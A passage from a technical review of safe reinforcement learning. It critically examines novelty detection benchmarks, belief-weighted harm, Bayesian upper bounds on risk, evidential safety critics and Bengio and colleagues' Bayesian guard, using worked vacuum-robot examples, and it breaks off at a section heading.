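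The method also requires that similar states call for similar actions and that similar actions in those states have similar effects. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), who instead estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, object in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* that nearby states may not be similarly safe. A vacuum cleaner with its wheels two centimetres from the edge of the top stair is safe, but two centimetres past the edge it is falling. If an ordinary step covers five centimetres, both positions are within θ of the same stored case, so the method gives both a risk of 0.

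The choice of units adds to this difficulty. Suppose the robot's state consists of its position in metres and its battery charge in per cent. Moving one metre, which could take it over the edge, then counts as much as losing 1% of charge. If the designers record position in centimetres, the same move counts a hundred times as much. García and Fernández accept that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems, and they chose tasks on which earlier work had used it successfully.

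The assumption about similar states fails completely for Disguised. The agent's sensors put it at zero distance from a safe state, so its measured risk is 0. New has the opposite error. It is far from any stored case, so its measured risk is 1 although both actions are safe. With a baseline available, this false alarm does little harm, because the baseline takes one of the safe actions and the agent adds the state to its memory.

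### Novelty detection

Newer methods, called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection, replace the fixed distance threshold with a learned score. Researchers usually justify them on safety grounds. *DEEDEE* (2025), which reduces an earlier detector's hundreds of features to two, argues that recognising unseen environments lowers the risk of poor performance or unsafe behaviour. A review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), presents detection as protection against events that nobody could anticipate when specifying the system. A planner can also use a novelty score before it acts. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) use one to keep a robot's planned movements close to its world model's training data. They report that the robot needs less training data, which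 is a different benefit from having fewer accidents.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used two benchmarks to test how well the detectors work. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, they compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way into further flights. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, they extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task.

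The table gives the average AUROC for five detectors, which here compares time steps with the fault to time steps without it.

| Detector | What raises the score | One task, nine faults | Six tasks, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE density | few normal states nearby | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average normal state, adjusted for normal variation | 0.649 | 0.827 |
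| Ensemble disagreement | different predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| PEDM | next state differs from all predictions | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| ACTI | unusual fit of models that predict forwards and backwards | not tested | 0.958 |

The detectors that check what happened after an action did best in both benchmarks. ACTI, the new method, uses one model to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one. It compares how well each model fits with how well it normally fits at that point in an episode, and averages the result over 20 steps. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

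The larger benchmark's main comparison leaves out the two hardest faults of the smaller one, so the higher figures in the last column do not mean that detection has improved. In one of these faults, the sensor readings arrive up to ten steps late. A late reading looks familiar because it shows a state the spacecraft was in a moment ago. Mittag and colleagues note that methods based only on density or distance cannot detect this fault, and the best detector reached an AUROC of just 0.697. This fault is a realistic version of Disguised, in which the observation is ordinary but no longer matches the world.

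A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. On LunarLander, PEDM had the best average AUROC but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its designers cautiously set the alarm threshold at the highest score seen in normal flights held back for calibration. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also flag 38% of the normal ones.

Neither benchmark measures whether novelty predicts harm. In the larger one, Mittag and colleagues graded the severity of each fault by how much it changed the data, for example by the average difference between the altered and original readings. Three of the four faults in the main comparison were edits to recordings of finished runs, so the policy never acted on the altered readings and these faults could not have caused a crash. The results show that the detectors recognise changes, but finding out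 which changes are dangerous would require a separate test.

### The chance of harm under a state belief

An agent with incomplete sensor data can keep a state belief, which gives each possible state a probability. If b(s) is the probability of state s and ρ(s) is the chance of harm from there, the chance of harm given the belief is the average of the two:

harm(b) = Σₛ b(s) ρ(s)

Entropy, H(b), is the usual measure of how uncertain a belief b is, and it depends only on the probabilities that b assigns to states. The formula is the same as for the entropy of a policy, with states in place of actions.

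Suppose the agent is in one of two states. In one it is safe whatever it does, and in the other it always falls.

| Belief in the safe state | Belief in the fatal state | Entropy, in bits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy of the agent's belief about its state is the same for a 10% and a 90% chance of harm, and it is 0 when the agent is certain to fall. No threshold on entropy can separate dangerous beliefs from harmless ones, because the formula doesn't include which state is fatal. A vacuum cleaner that is equally likely to be on any of 1,024 patches of floor in a house without stairs has a high entropy, 10 bits, but no chance of falling.

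The values of ρ(s) must be calculated for the policy the agent follows, which has to choose the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the stairs are either to the robot's left or to its right, with equal probability, and it must drive one way without being able to see them. It falls with probability 0.5 whichever way it drives. Averaging the values of ρ(s) for a robot that could see the stairs would wrongly give 0, because that robot would drive away from them in both states.

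### When more information prevents harm

The robot between the two possible staircases would be safe if it knew which state it was in, because it would then drive away from the real staircase. Knowing the state would not help an agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the safe state and 0.1 to the fatal one, because no action prevents the fall in the fatal state. A perfect sensor would reduce the entropy of that agent's belief from 0.47 bits to 0, but the chance of harm, averaged over the possible sensor readings, would still be 0.1.

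Information lowers the chance of harm only if some possible observation would change what the agent does. Suppose a robot thinks the stairs are on its left with probability 0.9. Without more information, it drives right and has a 0.1 chance of falling. Now suppose it can first use a sensor that identifies the correct side 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates that the stairs are on the right, the probability that they are on the left drops only to about 0.69, so the robot still drives right. On average, the sensor reduces the entropy of the robot's belief about the stairs from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, but the chance of a fall stays at 0.1. With a sensor that is correct 95% of the time, the same reading lowers the probability to 0.32. The robot then drives left, and its overall chance of a fall drops to 0.05.

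Gathering the information may itself be dangerous. If the robot has to drive up to the edge to get the better reading, and falls 6% of the time while doing so, its total chance of a fall is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05, or about 0.11, which is slightly higher than if it didn't take the reading.

The next table applies familiarity, entropy and belief-weighted harm to the six situations. The agent's belief covers both the state and the model of the world, because in the New situation the agent knows which state it is in but not which of its two models is right.

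| Situation | Risk by familiarity | Entropy of the belief, in bits | Belief-weighted harm | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The familiarity column assumes that the memory contains every state the agent knows, regardless of how its visits there ended. Familiarity and entropy single out New, which is harmless. Belief-weighted harm matches the agent's estimate of its chance of harm, and that estimate is wrong only in New and Disguised.

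### Uncertainty about the state and about the world

In New, the agent is unsure how the world behaves, and in the staircase example it is unsure which state it is in. A robot may be unsure about both. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) describe a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. The robot cannot tell whether its position estimate is wrong or its wheels have stopped responding normally, and it needs the answer to one question to settle the other. Banerjee and Goan argue that the two uncertainties therefore do much more damage together than separately.

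Their experiment uses Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained a policy under normal conditions, then tested it with some sensor readings hidden, with changed dynamics such as a heavier torso or delayed actions, and with both problems at once. In one severe case, hidden readings alone reduced performance by 19%, and changed dynamics alone reduced it by 27%. Both together reduced it by 77%, more than the 46% sum of the separate reductions, and the robot fell over.

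This case is not typical. Banerjee and Goan tested 120 configurations and counted an effect as meaningful if the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance. About 13% of the configurations met this standard, and another 12% showed a smaller excess. In the remaining three quarters, the combined loss was no greater than the sum. Meaningful effects occurred in about 23% of configurations with delayed actions, compared with 9% of those without.

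The experiment shows that hidden readings and delayed actions can compound, but it doesn't establish that confusion between state and dynamics is the reason. The cause could be purely mechanical. Suppose a walking robot stays upright as long as each foot lands within five centimetres of the right spot. If hidden readings and delayed actions each cause an error of three centimetres, the robot copes with either one alone but falls when the two errors add up to six. To test their explanation, Banerjee and Goan would need to measure what the policy has inferred about the robot's position and mechanics.

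They propose a number, κ, to detect the dangerous combination. By definition it is the mutual information between the state s and the dynamics m, which measures how much learning one would reveal about the other:

κ = H(s) + H(m) − H(s, m)

H(s, m) is the entropy of the joint belief about both. Because this belief is too complex to compute for a real robot, Banerjee and Goan drop the last term and replace the first two with simpler quantities. The result no longer measures how closely the two uncertainties are linked. Suppose the robot is unsure which of two positions it is in and whether its wheel is loose, with one bit of entropy for each. The mutual information is zero if the two questions are unrelated and one bit if the answer to one settles the other, but the sum of the first two terms is two bits in both cases. Banerjee and Goan acknowledge that the sum overstates the mutual information,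 but they argue that the two rise and fall together, which this example contradicts.

What they compute in the experiment is:

κ ≈ prediction error + hidden + delay × (1 + hidden)

The prediction error measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much worse than usual five networks predict the robot's next movement. "Hidden" is the fraction of sensor readings that the experimenters removed, and "delay" is 0.3 for each step of delay they added to the actions. The last two come from the experiment's settings, which a robot with an unexpected fault would not know. A one-step delay adds 0.3 to κ even if the robot copes perfectly, and the average κ with delayed actions alone was 0.33.

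κ averaged 0.04 under normal conditions, 0.09 with hidden readings and 0.50 with both problems. This order follows largely from the formula. Banerjee and Goan set the threshold for the dangerous range at 0.5 after seeing these averages, so the same data cannot validate it. In the run they show, κ rose as high as 1.38 shortly before the robot lost speed. They describe κ as a possible early warning that still needs larger tests.

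When κ is high, the system Banerjee and Goan propose would suspend the task and make test movements to find the fault, but they have not tried this. Such movements would reduce harm only if the robot could use the diagnosis, and a two-legged robot that is losing its balance may fall while making them. The networks in the experiment stay fixed after their initial training, so they could not learn from the movements. Banerjee and Goan suggest adding a second set of networks that keeps learning.

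## Estimating the chance of harm from limited data

Many unfamiliar states are harmless, so a designer who wants to prevent accidents still has to estimate how likely accidents are, often from very little experience. With Bayesian statistics, the designer can include the agent's uncertainty in that estimate without using uncertainty as a substitute for the chance of harm.

### Ten crossings and a thousand

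Suppose the vacuum cleaner has crossed a newly waxed strip of floor beside the stairs ten times and has never fallen. Its observed rate of falls is zero, but even if its chance of falling were 5% per crossing, it would complete ten crossings without a fall more often than not.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each possible value of p, the chance of a fall, before the first crossing. With a uniform prior, like the one for the biased coin, the estimate after n crossings without a fall is:

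mean = 1/(n + 2)

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

Given the prior and the record, p lies below the upper bound with probability 0.95.

| Crossings, all safe | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Very different records can have the same mean. If the robot has crossed a second strip 1,198 times and fallen 99 times, the mean there is also 0.083, but the upper bound is only 0.097.

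### When the mean is enough

A Bayesian agent that decides only once and cares only about its expected return can ignore the difference between the two strips. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) describes such an agent as averaging the expected return over all models of the world, weighted by its belief in each. With a return of 10 for a safe crossing and −100 for a fall, the average is 10 − 110 × 0.083, or about 0.8, for both strips. If staying put returns 0, the agent should cross either one. The calculation already includes the agent's ignorance about the waxed strip, which is why the mean chance of a fall there is 0.083 instead of 0. On this view, an extra penalty for uncertainty would count the same ignorance twice.

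The prior may be wrong, which is one reason to look beyond the mean. A designer who starts as confident as if 98 safe crossings were already on record gets a mean of 0.009 after the ten real ones, about a ninth of the mean from the uniform prior. After 1,000 real safe crossings, the two means differ by only about a tenth. The Bayesian upper bound also depends on the prior, and the confident designer's bound after ten crossings is 0.027. Another upper bound needs no prior. It is the highest p at which ten safe crossings in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time, which is 0.26.

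Uncertainty about p also matters when an agent is used repeatedly. If 100 identical robots each cross the waxed strip once, the expected number of falls is 8.3, whether p is known to be 0.083 or is only estimated from ten safe crossings. But the probability of 20 or more falls is about 0.0002 if p is known and 0.10 if it is estimated, because all the robots share the same unknown p. This difference matters to an owner who would go bankrupt after 20 falls, but it need not matter to one whose losses are proportional to the number of falls.

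The agent may also be able to learn more before it acts. Suppose it can decline to act, for a return of 0, and can first ask an expert how the world works. The mean chance of harm is 0.5 in both Coin and New, but the expert's answer could change the agent's choice only in New. There, the agent would act if the answer was favourable and decline otherwise, which by its own beliefs is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since the mean is the same in both cases, an agent that can ask needs its whole belief about p, even if it is not averse to risk.

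Eriksson and Dimitrakakis build in an aversion directly. With ξ(μ) for the agent's belief in model μ and E[R | μ] for the expected return under that model, their agent maximises:

(1/β) ln Σ ξ(μ) exp(β × E[R | μ])

A negative β gives extra weight to the models with low returns, and as β approaches 0 the result approaches the ordinary average. With β = −0.05, Coin is worth −45 and New −86, so the agent prefers known bad odds to unknown ones. The experiments give little evidence that using a negative β prevents accidents. In a grid world, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically and differed slightly in how often they fell. In an option-pricing task, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like ordinary ones. The formula suggests the reverse, since an agent should become less cautious as β approaches 0.

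In the six situations, replacing the mean with an upper bound changes only New.

| Situation | Mean of the agent's belief about harm | 95% upper bound | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Trap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound moves further from the true chance of harm in New, because it is cautious about a place that turns out to be harmless, and it gives no protection in Disguised.

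### An upper bound on risk during exploration

Mitta and colleagues apply an upper bound of this kind to an agent that is still learning. The agent can observe which states within a few steps are unsafe, but it has to learn where its actions lead. For each state and action, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the estimate for falls to more than two outcomes and has one count for each possible next state. The agent adds 1 to a count whenever it observes that transition, and dividing the count by the total gives the transition's mean probability, p̄.

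The agent uses these means in the limited-horizon recursion for the chance of harm, with a minimum in place of the average over the policy's actions:

ρ̄ⁿ⁺¹(s, a) = Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) minₐ′ ρ̄ⁿ(s′, a′)

Taking the minimum assumes that, after the first action, the agent takes whichever actions it believes are safest. Mitta and colleagues need an assumption like this because the risk depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on its estimates of risk. The result is therefore the risk of taking an action and then trying to get to safety. If the agent carries on with its task instead, the chance of harm may be higher.

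Mitta and colleagues object that with the mean alone, an agent may prefer an action that has a slightly lower expected risk but that it knows much less about. They therefore also estimate the variance of the risk, V̄. For one step ahead, V̄ is just the variance of the probability of entering an unsafe state. For longer horizons they use an approximation:

V̄ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂ρ/∂pᵢ)(∂ρ/∂pⱼ) Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The derivatives measure how strongly the risk depends on each transition probability, and the covariances measure how uncertain the agent is about those probabilities. A transition adds to V̄ only if the agent is unsure of its probability and that probability affects the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The formula treats the risk as a linear function of the probabilities near their means, so it is least reliable when the agent has little data.

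The upper bound combines the mean and the variance:

Φ = ρ̄ + √(V̄ × C/(1 − C))

C is the required confidence. The bound follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance, so it is looser than a bound for one particular distribution. For the strip with ten safe crossings and C = 0.95, Φ is 0.42, compared with the exact value of 0.24. The agent may take any action whose Φ is within the designer's limit, and favours those with higher action values. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

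The required confidence C falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state, and Φ then falls towards the mean, so the agent can try actions it would have rejected at first. But C depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action. The agent therefore judges an untried action in a familiar state almost entirely by the mean of that action's prior.

Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent tries every action in every reachable state infinitely often. An agent that refuses dangerous actions will not do this. The researchers accept that safe learning may leave parts of the environment unexplored.

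### A bridge and three priors

The main test is a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe states. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.96 and otherwise slips in another. The agent sees and plans two steps ahead. The uninformative prior gives all outcomes the same count. The weak prior makes the intended direction most likely but sets the chance of each slip at 6.25%, while the accurate prior sets it at the true value of 1%. The table shows averages over ten agents that could move in four directions or stay put.

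| Prior | Limit on Φ | Episodes that reached the goal | Episodes that ended in an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 81% | 10.8% |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 34% | 27.9% |
| Weak | 0.33 | 85% | 6.4% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 77% | 0.1% |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 81% | 2.9% |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 84% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | none | 28% | 66.0% |

(The second and last rows cover 1,500 episodes, the others 500.)

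With the same limit of 0.01, the agent with the accurate prior entered unsafe states about 29 times as often as the agent with the weak prior. The first agent correctly calculated that standing next to an unsafe state carried a 1% chance of slipping into it, which the limit allowed, so it stood there and sometimes slipped. The second agent overestimated that chance and stayed one square further away. A low number of accidents can therefore come from a pessimistic estimate as well as from an accurate one.

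The limit of 0.01 also applies to each decision, not to the whole episode. A 1% chance of harm on each of the 22 moves in the shortest crossing gives about a 20% chance of harm over the whole crossing.

With the uninformative prior, the strict limit led to more accidents than the lenient one. Near an unsafe state, the agent with the strict limit judged every action too risky, so it fell back on the action with the lowest mean risk. All the means were equal at first, so it picked at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then had the lowest mean risk, and the agent chose it again on every later visit without trying the others. In one run, it kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped off. The upper bound did not affect this behaviour, because the fallback rule uses only the mean.

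A larger set of actions caused a similar problem. When the agent could also move diagonally, using the weak prior and a limit of 0.01, it reached the goal in only 17.6 of 500 episodes and ended in an unsafe state in 14.5.

In a Pac-Man maze with about 4,000 states, two agents trained until they had won more than 75% of their games. The agent that planned two steps ahead lost 77 games before reaching that level, and the one that planned three steps ahead lost 68. An agent trained by Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its games. Mitta and colleagues caution that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so a lower limit on Φ might have had the same effect as planning further ahead. Comparisons with Q-learning also can't separate the benefit of using the variance from the benefit of estimating risk at all.

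### Caution from uncertainty about rewards

Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can recognise an unsafe state. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agent knows what its actions will lead to, but is unsure how good or bad the results are in situations it has never met.

One method trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations. In a new situation, the agent repeatedly draws N of the networks' predictions, averages the k that are worst for its current policy, and improves the policy against that average. With k = 1 and N = 20, it uses only the worst of each 20 predictions, and with k = N, it averages all N. The method approximates CVaR across models.

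In the first test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training, the agent also sees pictures of clothing and letters. An agent that maximised the predicted reward asked for help with fewer than 2% of clothing pictures, since at least one of the ten wrong labels usually had a high predicted reward. The most cautious agent, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help with 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, but fewer than 2% of digits.

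These high figures come from a version in which the agent works out a separate policy for each picture. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of them. The worst reward function is then the one with the lowest average over thousands of pictures, and it may be quite favourable for any particular picture. The agent's caution therefore depends on how many situations it considers at once.

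The cautious agent did not ask for help with some letters, including o, s and i, which look like 0, 5 and 1. As in Disguised, the agent's experience gave it no reason for doubt.

Another test had no help action. The reward for a correct answer rose from 1 for a zero to 10 for a nine, but the penalty for a wrong answer also rose, from 2/9 to 11/9. When shown images of clothing, cautious agents chose lower digits, which limited the loss. A novelty detector could not have done this by itself, because nobody had told the agent which actions were safe. In a third test, a signal showed whether help was available, and the cautious agents never asked for help when it was unavailable, which carried a penalty of 11/9.

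Agents also needed enough data to act cautiously. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first test with noisy rewards and 1%, 10% or 100% of the training digits. With 1%, agents designed to be more cautious were no more likely to ask for help. They had not learned that asking for help reliably gave a reward of 0.25, so they were as uncertain about it as about every other option and could not use their uncertainty to choose. With 10%, the link between the cautious setting and asking for help was stronger than with all the data.

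In the last test, a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, and the penalty for hitting one was twice the car's speed. After training, obstacles also appeared on the road. Ordinary agents drove at full speed, as in training, while cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks in the ensemble had predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it. Without those predictions, the agent would have had no reason to slow down.

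The current method needs a list of all the states and an exact calculation of each policy's value, and it does not cover uncertainty about where actions lead. It also gives no probability of harm. The agent becomes cautious in the same way whether a network predicts a crash or a lower reward for a harmless waste of time.

### Risk and uncertainty from one critic

For each action, the critic in Shithil and Liu's system, SEVI, separately estimates the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty about that risk. If either estimate reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over, as in Recovery RL. SEVI's recovery policy learned from 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task.

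The critic learns a discounted score, like the safety critics described earlier. It limits each target y to between 0.01 and 0.99 and converts it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). It then treats these values as draws from a bell curve whose mean and variance are unknown. For every state and action, the network outputs four numbers that describe its belief about that curve. The best guess for the mean is m, the strength of the evidence for it is ν, and α and β describe the variance. The two quantities for the monitor are:

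risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

epistemic uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

Evidential networks learn to output such evidence directly. They need only one calculation per action, while an ensemble needs one for each member.

The uncertainty is a variance in log-odds, so it is hard to interpret as a margin of safety. At the USB task's threshold of 0.45, one standard deviation would raise a risk of 0.05 to about 0.09, but a risk of 0.5 to about 0.66.

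Averaging log-odds also distorts the estimated risk when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an action causes a violation 10% of the time. Its targets are 0.99 in a tenth of cases and 0.01 in the rest, or about 4.6 and −4.6 in log-odds. Their average is −3.7, which converts back to a risk of 0.025 instead of 0.1. A suitable threshold can correct for some of this, but the output is not a direct estimate of the chance of harm.

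Shithil and Liu tested what each trigger contributes. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Task | Risk alone | Risk or uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a block (simulated) | 234 | 154 | 34.2% |
| Fit a nut on a peg (simulated) | 360 | 310 | 13.9% |
| Plug in a USB connector (real robot) | 32 | 15 | 53.1% |
| Total | 626 | 479 | 23.5% |

Using both triggers led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone, which implies about 695 events with uncertainty alone. Uncertainty was therefore the weaker signal, but using it together with risk worked better than using risk alone.

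With both triggers, the robot's success rate rose by 4 percentage points on the block task and 17 on the USB task. This is evidence that the second trigger does more than make the recovery policy take over more often, since excessive interruptions should make the task harder. A lower risk threshold could also make the policy take over more often.

The separate test of the critic's predictions is harder to interpret. The version with both triggers raised fewer false alarms than the version with only the risk trigger in all six test conditions. On the nut task under changed conditions, for example, false alarms fell from 46% of safe runs to 17%. Adding a trigger cannot reduce alarms if nothing else changes, so the two versions must have differed in something else, perhaps the risk threshold. The improvement in prediction therefore cannot all be due to the extra trigger.

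Even the full system predicted poorly on the nut task when the positions of the nut and peg changed. It detected 48% of the runs that led to a violation. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65, still better than an ensemble's 0.59.

The method also needs failures to learn from. For each task, Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to choose both thresholds, in addition to the labelled failures that trained the critic. When they changed the thresholds by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 9%, but they don't report how the number of unsafe events changed. They tested the method on three manipulation tasks, only one of them on a real robot, and they don't guarantee that violations will not happen.

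### Whether evidential networks measure ignorance

Shithil and Liu checked whether the critic's uncertainty reflects a lack of data. They recorded 200 runs in which the robot got stuck between two ports on a circuit board, then trained critics on 10%, 50% or 100% of them. On 50 other runs from the same place, critics trained on more data had lower uncertainty throughout the 100 steps before the robot got stuck.

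This is the right direction, but several papers dispute that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse a broad class of these networks, including the regression method that SEVI uses. They conclude that the networks' uncertainty does not match the distribution that a faithful measure should estimate. One problem they examine is identifiability, or whether the data can determine the network's outputs.

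This problem arises in SEVI because the fit to the data depends only on m, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). With α = 2, the values ν = 1 and β = 1 fit exactly as well as ν = 9 and β = 1.8, because the combination equals 1 for both pairs. But the epistemic uncertainty is 1 with the first pair, which would trigger recovery on all three of SEVI's tasks, and 0.2 with the second, which would trigger it on none. The choice between the pairs depends on an extra training penalty that discourages strong evidence for wrong predictions, so the uncertainty depends partly on how much weight the designers give that penalty.

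Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a related result, mainly for classification networks. Training pulls the network's predicted distribution towards a target that does not depend on the number of examples, so some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. They argue that these methods succeed in practice because they work as novelty detectors. They propose training models on random resamples of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the variation in those models' predictions. This makes the uncertainty depend on the amount of data again, but requires more computation.

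Recent work still raises this objection. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, states that evidential methods often don't become less uncertain with more data, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that they are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty. SEVI's uncertainty did fall as the data increased from 10% to 100%, which is a counterexample to the thesis's claim, though only for one small region. It doesn't refute the theoretical results, which concern the size of the uncertainty and its behaviour with unlimited data. Ten times as many independent observations should cut the variance of a simple average to about a tenth, but Shithil and Liu don't report how much SEVI's uncertainty fell, so the two can't be compared.

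*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential networks to estimate relevance from users' clicks, acknowledges that the theoretical criticism applies to its own method. It defends the technique more modestly, citing the view that practitioners should treat the output as a useful rule of thumb instead of an exact measure. Jürgens and colleagues themselves note that tasks such as novelty detection need only relative uncertainty, so that less familiar inputs get higher scores.

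SEVI's recovery trigger needs little more than such a ranking, because designers set its threshold using labelled runs. But they would have to check the threshold again after retraining the critic on more data, since the same score may then correspond to a different amount of ignorance. They also couldn't safely add the score to the predicted risk to get an upper bound, as Mitta and colleagues do with their variance, because that calculation requires an accurate measure of the uncertainty's size.

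## Proofs that an agent which defers when uncertain avoids harm

Shithil and Liu needed dozens of failed runs to set the thresholds at which their recovery policy takes over. Some theorists instead try to prove in advance that an agent will avoid harm if it refuses to act, or lets someone else act, whenever it is too uncertain. They replace a network's rough estimate of uncertainty with exact probabilities or distances. Each proof also needs a premise that connects the agent's ignorance with danger.

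Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience indicates which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because it restarts after each episode, but a surgical robot cannot do that. The proofs in this section therefore assume that the agent can refuse an action or that it has a mentor, a human or a trusted program that can choose actions for it.

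### The worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the chance of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They start with a list of theories, each giving probabilities for the agent's observations and for harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as data come in. A guard then computes a bound on the chance of harm for each proposed action and blocks the action if the bound is above a limit.

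Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two theories about the waxed strip beside the stairs. Under the optimistic theory, which has a weight of 0.9, the chance of a fall is 0.01 per crossing. Under the pessimistic theory, which has a weight of 0.1, it is 0.6. The mean is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, so a guard that blocks actions only when the mean chance of harm is above 0.1 lets the vacuum cleaner cross. If the pessimistic theory is true, the vacuum cleaner falls on 60% of crossings. Bengio and colleagues would use the highest chance of harm among the theories that are still plausible, which here is 0.6.

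They define "plausible" in two ways. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guard picks the theory τ̃ with the highest product of weight and harm:

τ̃ = argmax P(τ | D) × h(τ)

D is the data, P(τ | D) is the weight of theory τ given the data, and h(τ) is the chance of harm under that theory. In the example, the products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the guard picks the pessimistic theory. With τ* for the true theory, the theorem is that once there are enough data:

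h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃)

With enough independent data, the true theory has the largest weight. The product of weight and chance of harm is at least as large for τ̃ as for the true theory. Since τ̃ has no more weight than the true theory, its chance of harm must be at least as high.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and with too little the guard can underestimate the chance of harm. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and a chance of harm of 0.05, while the other has a weight of 0.9 and a chance of harm of 0.01. The products are 0.005 and 0.009, so the guard uses the second theory's chance of harm, 0.01, which is a fifth of the true value.

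An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions influence what it sees next. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every step:

h(τ*) ≤ highest h(τ) among the plausible theories, provided that α < δ × P(τ*)

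P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory. Unlucky data can lower the true theory's weight, but the proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average. By a standard inequality, the probability that the weight ever drops below δ times its starting value is then at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price, which can only rarely multiply many times over if holding the share brings no profit on average.

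The two theories about the waxed strip illustrate the theorem. Suppose their prior weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and α = 0.02. One safe crossing lowers the pessimistic theory's weight from 0.1 to 0.043. A second lowers it to 0.018, which is below α, so the bound drops from 0.6 to 0.01. If the pessimistic theory is true, the probability of two safe crossings in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The bound is therefore wrong in 16% of trials if a fall ends the trial, and the theorem allows up to 0.02/0.1, or 20%. To bring that limit below 5%, the designers would need an α below 0.005.

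To choose α, the designers therefore need a lower bound on the prior weight of the true theory, although they don't know which theory is true. A guard with a limit of 0.1 would also have blocked both crossings, so evidence that the strip is safe would have to come from a source other than the crossings.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

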